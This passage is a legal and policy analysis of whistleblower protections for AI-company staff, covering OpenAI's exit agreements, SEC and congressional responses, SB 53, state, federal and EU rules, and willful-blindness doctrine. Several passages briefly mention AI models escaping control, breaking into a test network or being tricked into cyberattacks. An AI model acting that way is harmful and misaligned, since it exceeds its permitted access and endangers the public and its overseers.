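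Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, were more cautious about the clauses as a whole. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, they saw "some chance" that a company would fail if it tried to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but added that the threat of a lawsuit could discourage people even if the company would eventually lose. The noncompete experiments, in which recruiters obeyed clauses that were void in their states, support the second point.

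### What California already prohibited

California tightened its rules on gag clauses after the 2019 law that Sockin and colleagues studied. Since January 2022, the Silenced No More Act has barred employers from using separation agreements to stop departing employees disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. Employees may tell anyone, including a newspaper, about harassment, discrimination or any other conduct they have reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. A clause that breaks this rule is unenforceable.

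If a nondisparagement clause restricts what an employee can say about workplace conditions, the act also requires the agreement to state, in substance, that she may still discuss conduct she has reason to believe is unlawful. OpenAI's paragraphs on secrecy and disparagement contain no such statement. They make an exception for sexual harassment and abuse, and a general one for rights that nobody can waive. An arbitrator would probably have refused to enforce the clause against an engineer who had publicly described racial discrimination, but the engineer couldn't have learned that from reading the clause.

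OpenAI's seven-day deadline, however, was probably lawful under the act, which requires employers to give employees at least five business days to consider a separation agreement and to tell them they may consult a lawyer. A week normally contains five business days, and the release mentioned legal advice.

California's main whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report suspected violations of law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Employers may not adopt rules that prevent such reports. Bullock and Arnold called it the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies, and pointed out that it covers only violations of law. An unsafe product launch usually didn't break the law in 2024.

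### Federal labour law on severance terms

Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. In February 2023, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces that law, ruled in *McLaren Macomb* on a hospital that had offered furloughed staff severance agreements barring them from disparaging it or disclosing the terms. The board held that merely offering such broad clauses was unlawful, because they could deter people from exercising their rights. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without endorsing all of the board's reasoning, and in 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance based on a broad reading of the decision.

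OpenAI's clause was similar in breadth to the hospital's. Unlike the hospital's, it had an exception for protected collective activity, but a software engineer might not have known that this included comparing exit terms with former colleagues. The law also doesn't protect supervisors, so it would have excluded some of the people who knew most. Because the law concerns working conditions, it probably covered an engineer's complaint that staff had to work through the night before a launch, but probably not a complaint that the model itself was dangerous.

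The table applies these rules, and the securities rule discussed next, to things a former engineer might have wanted to say in early 2024.

| What she says | To whom | Her position under the law of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A manager discriminated against staff | A newspaper | Protected by California's Silenced No More Act |
| The exit terms are unfair | Former colleagues | Probably protected by labour law, unless she was a supervisor |
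| The company misled investors about a failed test | The SEC | Protected by federal securities law |
| A lawful launch is dangerous | A federal agency | Permitted by the release in an existing inquiry; otherwise doubtful |
| A lawful launch is dangerous | A newspaper | No whistleblower law; she could only argue that the contract was invalid |

The exit agreements were most open to legal challenge where they covered ordinary workplace wrongdoing. To defend the kind of warnings the 2024 letter was about, a former employee had to rely on the contract-law argument about consideration.

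### Rule 21F-17 and the July 2024 complaint

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices fraud against investors. Its Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, prohibits any action to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards, even though the agreements let them file complaints.

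A whistleblower whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives between 10 and 30% of what the SEC collects. Bullock and Arnold reported that the agency had paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people since 2012. The average is about $5 million each, though a few enormous awards raise it.

On 13 July 2024, The Washington Post reported that unnamed whistleblowers had filed a complaint about OpenAI's agreements and had written to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler. They made four main allegations:

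- The nondisparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- Staff had to waive the compensation that Congress had created to encourage whistleblowers.

They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement and to make the company tell current and former staff about their rights.

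The first allegation looks overstated, since paragraph 5 of the published release preserved the right to give information in proceedings before any federal agency. The second is harder to judge. Paragraph 12 required the chief operating officer's consent to disclose confidential information. The exception in paragraph 5 used the words "nothing herein", so it applied only to the release itself. But the release also kept in force the separate confidentiality agreement that staff had signed when they joined. If that agreement had no exception for agencies, a careful reader could have concluded that she still needed permission to give them confidential information.

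The fourth allegation fits the release best. In paragraph 5, the employee gave up any monetary recovery if an agency pursued claims "on Employee's behalf". Most people deciding whether to contact the SEC would have taken this to mean that they would get nothing. OpenAI could fairly have argued that the employee hadn't waived an SEC award, because the SEC acts for the public and not on her behalf. But the rule concerns what impedes people from contacting the SEC, and the SEC had already penalised Monolith for letting employees file complaints while making them waive any award.

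OpenAI's record of never having cancelled anyone's units would not have been much of a defence either, because a company can break the rule with a threat it never carries out. In the SEC's first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a confidentiality statement used in internal investigations, although the agency said it knew of nobody the statement had prevented from coming forward.

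None of this would have helped someone whose worry had nothing to do with securities. An employee could have gone to the SEC if OpenAI had told investors that a model passed a safety test it had failed, but she would have had much less to report if the company had launched the model and told investors nothing. The fines are also tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. Monolith's penalty would have been about 0.0003% of OpenAI's valuation in early 2024.

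An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that the company had already removed the nondisparagement terms. No penalty or settlement over the exit papers is publicly known. This is weak evidence that the complaint failed, because the SEC investigates in private and often closes a case without announcing it.

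### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress took up the complaint quickly. On 22 July, five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) reports that they asked what the company was doing to meet its public safety commitments, how it measured its progress and how it dealt with cybersecurity threats. They also asked whether OpenAI would refrain from enforcing permanent nondisparagement agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had received a copy of the complaint, wrote separately on 1 August to request the agreements.

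Altman replied on X that day that in May the company had voided nondisparagement terms for current and former employees, along with the provisions on cancelling vested equity. His post didn't mention the exception for mutual agreements, so a senator relying on it would have thought everyone had been released from the terms. That October, OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns, which gave the senators some of the information they wanted about internal reporting. It had not published the agreements that Grassley requested.

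Warren and Trahan wrote a week after Grassley with more detailed questions about whistleblowers. They cited Reuters, Ars Technica and CNBC in describing OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, so members of Congress were learning about the company largely from the press. They could ask for more information, but a letter from individual members is not a subpoena, so a company can choose how much of it to answer.

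The letters had more effect on legislation. Grassley and Schatz backed a federal whistleblower bill the following year, and Trahan later helped draft a broader one.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text, which contains the first American whistleblower rules written specifically for such companies.

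The new rules protect a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies, but an engineer who runs the computing clusters and happens to see a colleague delete a failed test result probably doesn't. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

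The act doesn't mention former employees. A developer may not "enforce" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, and someone who signed a gag clause while employed could argue that she remains protected after leaving. Courts must also interpret the act liberally. But the legislature could have written "current or former" and didn't, so a cautious lawyer would warn her that she might not be covered.

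#### Dangers and broken promises

A covered employee can report what she has reasonable cause to believe is either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk" or a violation of the act's rules for AI developers.

The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

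Before the act passed, Bullock and Arnold described a hypothetical case that shows how much this leaves out. A company finds in testing that users can trick its new model into planning and carrying out cyberattacks that would cost tens of millions of dollars and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, it adds safeguards that staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and publicly misstates the test results. An employee reports this to the government.

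Tens of millions of dollars is far below $1 billion, so the danger might not be catastrophic unless the attacks could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. If criminals directed the model closely, the attack might not count as happening without meaningful human oversight. The employee would therefore have some doubt about whether the danger alone was enough for protection.

The second category might protect her. A large developer (annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead the public about whether it does. If her company's framework required effective safeguards before release, her report would describe a breach of law. Step 6 of the right-to-warn letter's argument, that whistleblower laws don't help because many of the risks break no law, is therefore less true in California than it was in 2024. A company's safety promises now partly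 determine what its staff can report, which gives the company a reason to make those promises vague.

The act also preserves section 1102.5 rights for staff who aren't covered employees, so the cluster engineer can report a breach of the framework to the authorities even though she can't rely on the new rule about catastrophic danger.

#### Recipients, contracts and the burden of proof

The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or private organisations such as METR. A developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents protected reports. Under this rule, OpenAI's 2024 release would have needed a clearer exception for an engineer who approached the attorney general on her own initiative.

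A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees, give the reporter monthly updates, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter. A director accused in a report doesn't receive that report. OpenAI's written policy lets its Compliance team decide which safety concerns go further, but Compliance has no such choice for reports that fall under the act. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the act overall but credited it with recognising that staff need a secure channel and need to be told their rights.

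An employee who claims she was punished for a protected report must first show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. That standard is much higher than "more likely than not", so a company that convinces a court there was a 60% chance it would have dismissed her anyway still loses.

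In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe an OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch conclude that almost nobody can prove retaliation in a case like this. SB 53 could make a difference in such disputes, because she wouldn't have to prove that her objections were the main reason for her dismissal. But the objections would have to fit the act's categories, and harm to children from a chatbot may well not be a catastrophic risk as California defines it.

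### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law is unusually strong. Section 740 of the New York Labor Law protects current and former employees, and some contractors, who report to a supervisor or a public body. They can report breaches of law and anything they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

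An engineer in OpenAI's New York office could therefore report a lawful but dangerous launch to a government body with more confidence than a colleague in San Francisco could. She wouldn't have to work in safety or show that 50 people might die. New York's law doesn't specifically void contrary contracts, so she might still need a court to refuse to enforce a gag clause.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require independent audits from 2028. Staff there already have protection under the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which since January 2025 has covered good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety, as well as breaches of law. Sayidali and colleagues wrote that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations and named New York as the exception, but Illinois is now another. The act protects former employees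 less fully. It forbids an employer from retaliating by interfering with their next job, but that wouldn't clearly stop a company from excluding them from a share sale.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with five other senators from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cited AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as one reason for the bill, and reported that 22 groups had urged the committee's chairman to support it.

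It would protect reports of a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of legal violations and of security weaknesses that might let a foreign country steal a model. Bullock and Arnold say it would protect both current and former employees. The employee in their hypothetical could report the model to a federal official without proving that anyone had broken the law or that the damage would exceed $1 billion.

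The phrase "substantial and specific" would still exclude some people. Bullock and Arnold thought it probably wouldn't cover fears of highly speculative future harm. An employee who had watched a model break into a test network would have a specific danger to report, but the phrase might not cover someone who believed that the whole industry was moving towards systems nobody could control, which is roughly what worried many of the letter's signatories.

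The bill would address gag clauses by barring any contract or condition of employment from waiving the rights it creates. This would go further than OpenAI's 2024 memo to former staff, which released individuals but left every AI company free to write similar clauses later.

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hadn't settled the matter after 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and a jury, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. She would have at least three years to file. This process could still be slow for someone in a dispute over units whose value might rise or fall by millions of dollars in six months.

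The bill would not protect reports to journalists or watchdog groups. Bullock and Arnold thought this restriction sensible because a broader law might let disgruntled employees hand valuable secrets to competitors. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposed protecting public disclosure where other reporting has failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. This is close to the fourth request in the right-to-warn letter and to the European rule. Congress could adopt it without protecting leaks in general, since the employee would have to show why the official routes weren't enough.

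In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues report that this version also covers contractors. Neither proposal had become law when they wrote in August.

Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte also released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which includes its own whistleblower protections. But the draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If the final wording covered SB 53's whistleblower sections, staff could lose the anonymous channel and the quarterly reports to directors unless the federal law replaced them. General whistleblower statutes such as section 1102.5 would be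 at less risk because they aren't specific to AI.

### The European Union

Under Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive applies to reports of violations of the act from 2 August 2026. The directive covers anyone who learned of a violation through work, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former workers. They may report inside the company, to a public authority or, in the limited situations that OpenAI's policy lists for its European staff, to the press. Nobody can waive these rights by contract.

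The directive covers violations, not dangers. But the AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A former employee in Dublin who knew her company had skipped the risk assessment could therefore report a violation, while an American would have to work out whether any law applied. If the company punished her, it would have to prove it had other reasons.

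Someone who had worked only in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on this. Each EU country has its own version of the directive, and American courts wouldn't normally apply it to a contract governed by California law.

| Law | Who is covered | Former staff | What they may report | To whom | Contrary contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks at frontier developers | Not mentioned | Catastrophic danger; breaches of the act's AI rules | Attorney general, federal authorities, some people inside the company | Company may not make or enforce them |
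| New York, section 740 | Employees and some contractors | Yes | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger | Supervisors and public bodies | No specific rule |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Partly | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger | Supervisors and public bodies | Bars rules that prevent reports to government |
| Federal AI bill, not law in August 2026 | AI company staff | Yes | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger; security weaknesses | Government and people inside the company | Rights can't be waived |
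| EU AI Act and directive | Anyone who learned of it through work | Yes | Breaches of the AI Act | Company, authorities, sometimes the public | Rights can't be waived |

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled information. The three believed it had punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. None of the American measures in the table covers an employee's conversations with a private safety organisation.

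Korbak had been the technical contact when OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spend six days examining its records on the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that the company gave him its reasons only verbally and never told him which conversation it objected to. Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang wrote that the company had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and hadn't been able to get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

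OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information involved the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Sharing that would be more serious than telling METR about a failed safeguard, because it could help someone attack the company's systems. But Chan reports that, according to the researchers' letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

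#### Charlie Bullock's point

Several politicians and commentators immediately described the three as whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, who had written about the federal bill with Arnold, withheld judgement on the dismissals but explained why the legal protection might not apply. He wrote that existing law generally protects Californians who take information to the government, law enforcement or people inside their company, but it doesn't protect those who give it to private third parties or the press.

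The text of SB 53 supports him. As safety researchers, all three were probably covered employees. But METR's staff were neither public officials nor OpenAI employees, so a conversation with them was not a protected report, even though OpenAI had invited METR in. The law would have protected Korbak if he had sent the same facts to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as long as Korbak reasonably believed they revealed a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Nolan notes that Bonta issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the same week as the dismissals.

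Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. If he had told his managers that the company was breaking its safety framework, that report was protected, and he would need to show only that it contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to meet the higher standard of proof. Neither side has publicly described such a report. The open culture that Korbak and colleagues recalled suggests they had raised concerns, but general disagreement about priorities wouldn't be enough for protection.

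Wang's case would be weaker if the facts about the inbox went against her, because an employer can dismiss someone who has made a protected report for conduct that would have got anyone else dismissed. The evidence would include how OpenAI had treated other staff who kept access they no longer needed. Outside these protections, California employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, so OpenAI's failure to put its reasons in writing was unlikely to be illegal in itself.

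Bullock also thought that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. A private organisation is unelected and may have weak security or connections to a competitor. Protection could let employees lawfully send confidential files to any group that called itself a safety organisation. The argument is less convincing for an evaluator that the company has already let into its offices and bound to secrecy. A legislature could protect reports to those evaluators alone, and the company would still have chosen who received its secrets. None of the laws in the table does this.

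#### After the dismissals

Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI has not done so, and in November it made METR one of its embedded assessors. But that programme limits private conversations between staff and assessors, which is the kind of restriction the three had feared.

Representative Greg Casar, who had called the dismissals outrageous, promised to demand an explanation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that by the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to continue a pause on its models until independent oversight existed. Like the 13 signatories in 2024, they were asking for voluntary protection, since no federal law yet gave the researchers a right to it.

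## Does silencing former staff count as avoiding knowledge?

Whistleblower laws protect people who know something and want to report it. Willful blindness is a separate doctrine that American courts apply when someone suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it. No court is known to have applied it to a company's exit agreements, so anyone applying it to OpenAI or Anthropic has to reason from the companies' documents and public statements.

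### The test from Global-Tech v. SEB

The leading case goes back to 1997, when the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply it with deep fryers. Pentalpha bought a fryer in Hong Kong that was made by the French company SEB and had no US patent markings. It copied everything except the fryer's looks, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied SEB's design. He missed SEB's patent and reported no infringement. When SEB sued, Pentalpha said it hadn't known about the patent.

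The US Supreme Court ruled against Pentalpha in 2011, by eight votes to one. Its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, sets two requirements for willful blindness:

1. The person believes there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The person takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Pentalpha's president held many US patents and knew that goods made for foreign markets usually don't carry US patent markings. The Court could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to give the company "plausible deniability" later. It also distinguished willful blindness from the lesser faults of recklessness and negligence. A reckless person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent person should have known of the risk but didn't.

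Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in his dissent that someone can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false, and so not know it. He also doubted that willful blindness is always as bad as knowledge, since that may depend on why the person stayed blind.

Willful blindness can substitute for knowledge where a law requires it, but it is not an offence in itself. An accuser would therefore have to name the fact that OpenAI's leaders avoided learning and a law under which knowing it would have mattered. "The dangers of AI" is too vague to count as such a fact. Many risk-related concerns involve no breach of law, so the doctrine can often serve only as a moral standard.

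The *Model Penal Code*, which many American states have drawn on for their criminal laws, contains a similar rule. A person knows a fact if he "is aware of a high probability of its existence", unless he actually believes it doesn't exist. Courts often treat this as a version of willful blindness, but Simons (2022) points out in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* that it doesn't require any avoidance. Suppose an executive thinks it 80% likely that his company is silencing departing staff and does nothing. He knows it under the Code's rule, but under Global-Tech he would count as knowing only if he also took steps to avoid confirming it.

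Simons thinks the Code's drafters meant "high probability" to be more than 50%, though courts rarely define the term. He defends the doctrine in principle but thinks courts should narrow it, or suspend it until research shows that people can apply it accurately and consistently. His doubts are a good reason to be cautious about applying it to executives whose emails nobody has published.

### When chosen ignorance is as bad as knowledge

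In *Criminally Ignorant*, the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch (2019) gives the most developed account of why the law may treat an ignorant person as if he knew. Sarch imagines the chief executive of a car company who suspects that middle managers are faking emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, the executive tells them not to bother, never to mention it again, and not to discuss it with engineers who might know. The executive's suspicion is correct, and Sarch thinks a court could punish him as if he had known about the fraud.

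Courts justify this by saying that willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge. According to a *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch accepts a restricted version of this claim, in which the two are equally culpable when a person culpably violates a duty to inform himself reasonably. Someone with a justification or excuse for not looking may be less culpable. Simons mentions another rationale, based on whether the person would most likely have gone ahead even if he had known. By that reasoning, an executive who would have launched a model regardless of its safety test results is not much less culpable for not having read them.

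Sarch also finds the Code's rule both too narrow and too broad. It excludes a smuggler who thinks there is a 30 to 40% chance that the suitcase contains drugs and deliberately doesn't open it, but it covers someone who puts the chance at 60%, has no feasible way to check and makes no effort to stay ignorant.

The car executive stopped information from reaching himself. OpenAI's exit papers did not do this directly, since no published term stopped a departing engineer from telling Altman what she thought of his safety tests. An order to staff not to tell him about failed tests would be a closer parallel, but no such order is publicly known.

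### What a company knows

These tests concern one person's mind, but people also accuse OpenAI as a company of avoiding knowledge. *United States v. Bank of New England*, reproduced on OpenJurist, is the 1987 appeals decision that courts and lawyers most often cite on what a company knows. On 31 occasions, a customer used several cheques to withdraw more than $10,000 in cash from the same branch, and the bank did not file the reports the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and two others knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The appeals court approved this instruction because large companies divide knowledge among their staff and shouldn't escape liability that way.

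This reasoning fits the exit papers well. Altman, Kwon and Lightcap had each signed a different document. If their knowledge is added together, OpenAI knew it was demanding silence in return for equity that people had already earned, even if none of the three had realized this. Lightcap's document contained both the equity terms and the ban, so a prosecutor might not need to combine what different people knew.

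Courts have become wary of this idea, known as collective knowledge. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, note that one of the bank's head tellers knew the transactions were reportable and deliberately didn't report them, so the court seemingly didn't need to combine what different employees knew. In 2010, another appeals court refused to let the government prove a false claim by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge", as Crowell & Moring (2010) summarised the ruling. The US Justice Department has also retreated from the idea, with officials saying in 2025 that they didn't want to hold companies liable for knowledge scattered among their staff.

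Legal scholars disagree about whether this wariness is justified. In 1997, Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein called the broadest version of the doctrine "a frightening bedtime story." According to *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, they read the bank case as implicitly requiring willful blindness before employees' knowledge can be combined. By contrast, Diamantis worries in *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* that if a court must find one employee who knew everything, a company automatically wins whenever its knowledge is spread among several people, which will happen often.

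Both camps could probably agree about a company that separates its staff on purpose. Nyquist and colleagues warn that courts are reluctant to let a company protect itself by deliberately compartmentalising information. Sarch would go further and attribute knowledge to a company when its employees culpably keep their colleagues ignorant. A University of Surrey press release describes his proposal as applying to senior managers who interfere with the flow of information so that nobody knows enough to be guilty.

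Whether OpenAI could have avoided knowledge by silencing people who left depends largely on which of these views one accepts. Suppose an engineer learns at work that a model failed a safety test. If a company knows whatever its employees know, it knew about the failure as soon as she did, and silencing her when she leaves can only hide what the company already knows. If only the executives' knowledge counts, the company could still avoid knowing, but an accuser would have to show that a particular executive suspected the failure and took steps not to learn of it.

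### Hiding, avoiding and being able to deny

The engineer's failed test can support three different charges against the executives who want her silence:

- They have read the results and don't want outsiders to see them. That is hiding.
- They suspect that the test failed, haven't looked, and don't want a public complaint to force them to look. That is avoidance.
- They want to be able to say afterwards that nobody told them, whatever they know or suspect now. That is preserving deniability.

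Hiding knowledge and avoiding it call for different remedies. Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that tort law, under which victims sue for damages, should make companies disclose what they know and rigorously investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. Letting the engineer speak would do much to remedy the hiding of a test result. But if the company never ran the test, she has no result to disclose, and someone has to run it.

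Deniability can overlap with either of the other charges. Pentalpha avoided learning about the patent so that it could deny knowing about it. An executive who already knows a fact can also keep his ability to deny it by making sure nobody writes it down.

The sociologist Linsey McGoey studies the wider practice of using what isn't known to gain or keep power, which she calls strategic ignorance. In *The logic of strategic ignorance*, McGoey (2012) studied how the US Food and Drug Administration licensed Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure. She found that doctors, regulators and manufacturers often competed to claim the least knowledge of how safe and effective drugs were. In the University of Essex's *Ignorance should be no defence when things go wrong* (2019), she accepts that a chief executive can't know everything staff do, but says that he benefits from not knowing. She adds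 that the legal principle against deliberately avoiding knowledge doesn't always hold in practice.

McGoey's idea covers many cases that the legal test excludes, because leaders can benefit from not knowing something even if they never suspected it or tried to avoid finding out. Showing that OpenAI's leaders benefited from ignorance is therefore easier than showing that they were willfully blind, but it is weaker evidence of how much they were to blame.

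### Could silencing people who left keep a company ignorant?

There are three reasons to think so. First, critics prompt outsiders to investigate, and the outsiders may find things the company didn't know. If Microsoft's false denial about the India tests was an honest mistake, a former employee of another company helped Microsoft learn something about its own product. A newspaper can also combine the accounts of several people who each saw part of a problem, or prompt an independent laboratory to run a test the company never ran.

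Another reason is that staff who see colleagues leave without explanation may learn to keep quiet, a form of organisational silence. This is less convincing for OpenAI before May 2024, because staff generally saw the nondisparagement clause only when they left. The last reason is that a board can lose a check on executives if former staff, who no longer depend on those executives, can't speak freely.

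The main objection to calling this avoidance of knowledge is that the company already had access to whatever a departing engineer knew. OpenAI's clause restricted what she told third parties, not what she told her managers, and she could have warned them at any time before she left. The clauses also look partly like boilerplate meant to protect the company's reputation, since OpenAI was already using one in 2017, before it tied silence to equity. Both OpenAI's release and Nanda's agreement with Anthropic let people give at least some information to government agencies, which a company trying to stay ignorant would be unlikely to allow.

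A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the objection depends on whether managers listen. Suppose the engineer's warning has a 30% chance of reaching the executives while she works there and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance that she publicises it after leaving. Without a gag clause, the executives would hear the warning 44% of the time (30% plus a fifth of the remaining 70%). A clause that always worked would lower that to 30%. But if warnings reached them 90% of the time while people were still employed, the clause would lower the chance only from 92% to 90%.

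So silencing former staff does most to keep executives ignorant when they already hear little from current staff. But an executive who wanted to stay ignorant could do so more directly by ending exit interviews or reacting badly to people who brought him bad news, neither of which requires a legal agreement.

### The test for each audience

The clauses may have kept an audience from learning something even if nobody intended that, so evidence of effect and evidence of purpose should be considered separately. The conclusions below are inferences from the public record. None of the scholarly works described above applies these ideas to OpenAI or Anthropic.

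#### Executives

OpenAI's leaders had heard many of the complaints before anyone published them. Kokotajlo says that Altman agreed in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety", and the managers who set launch schedules presumably knew when safety work was rushed. The exit agreements couldn't hide these facts from people who already knew them. No public evidence shows that any executive supported the nondisparagement clause to avoid confirming a suspicion about safety.

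The best example of something the exit papers may have hidden from an executive is their own terms. Altman says he didn't know that the papers threatened people's equity. Former staff had promised to keep the terms secret, so they couldn't warn him through the press, and few would have had a reason to write to him privately about a form his own company had sent them. If his account is true, the secrecy clause helped keep him ignorant for years of how OpenAI treated people who left. That effect would fall well short of showing that he wanted to be ignorant. The secrecy is also a weaker excuse for him because he had signed the agreement that contained the threat.

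Deniability fits somewhat better. Altman's ignorance, real or claimed, was useful to him when the story broke, which is the kind of benefit McGoey describes. But he didn't use it as a complete defence, since he wrote that he should have known. Nothing public shows that he arranged in advance to be able to claim ignorance.

There is even less evidence of avoidance by Anthropic's executives. They offered money for silence, and anyone with something urgent to say could refuse it. Anthropic also paid for Nanda's independent lawyer. It doesn't look like the company was trying to stop its own leaders from hearing about a problem, though its actions are compatible with wanting to keep the problem private.

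#### The board

OpenAI's clause probably left former staff free to write to a director, since a confidential letter to the company's own board arguably isn't a remark to a third party, or one calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. But a cautious person with $2 million at stake might not have relied on that reading. If she stayed silent, the directors could end up with neither her letter nor a newspaper story that would have prompted them to ask questions.

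The avoidance charge here would be that executives kept the directors ignorant, which is the situation Sarch discusses in his work on companies. That charge would require evidence that the executives wanted to stop former staff from reaching the board, and none is public. McCauley's testimony shows that directors distrusted what Altman told them, but the concerns she described came from senior leaders who still worked at OpenAI.

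Directors can also deliberately avoid knowledge. Under American corporate law, shareholders can sue directors who fail in their duty of oversight. One policy argument for these suits, called Caremark claims, is that they combat willful blindness. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) explains that liability depends on bad faith, which courts infer from signs such as how central the risk was to the company, how past warnings related to the later problem, and how clear the legal obligations were.

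By those signs, the OpenAI directors of 2023 don't look willfully blind, since they received Sutskever's evidence about Altman and removed him. Too little is public about what the later directors knew of the exit papers to judge them. OpenAI's 2026 policy may keep more from the board than the old clause did, because it lets the Compliance team decide which safety concerns go further. That arrangement has a practical purpose, but it controls information inside the company, which the old clause mostly didn't because it applied to people who were leaving.

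Nobody has said publicly whether Anthropic's directors knew about the severance clauses or wanted to hear from people who had signed them. Nanda's agreement let him make disclosures under British whistleblowing law, which protects some reports to an employer as well as to officials. So he could probably report serious wrongdoing inside the company, but he may not have been free to tell a director that the company was moving too fast if it was breaking no law.

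#### Regulators

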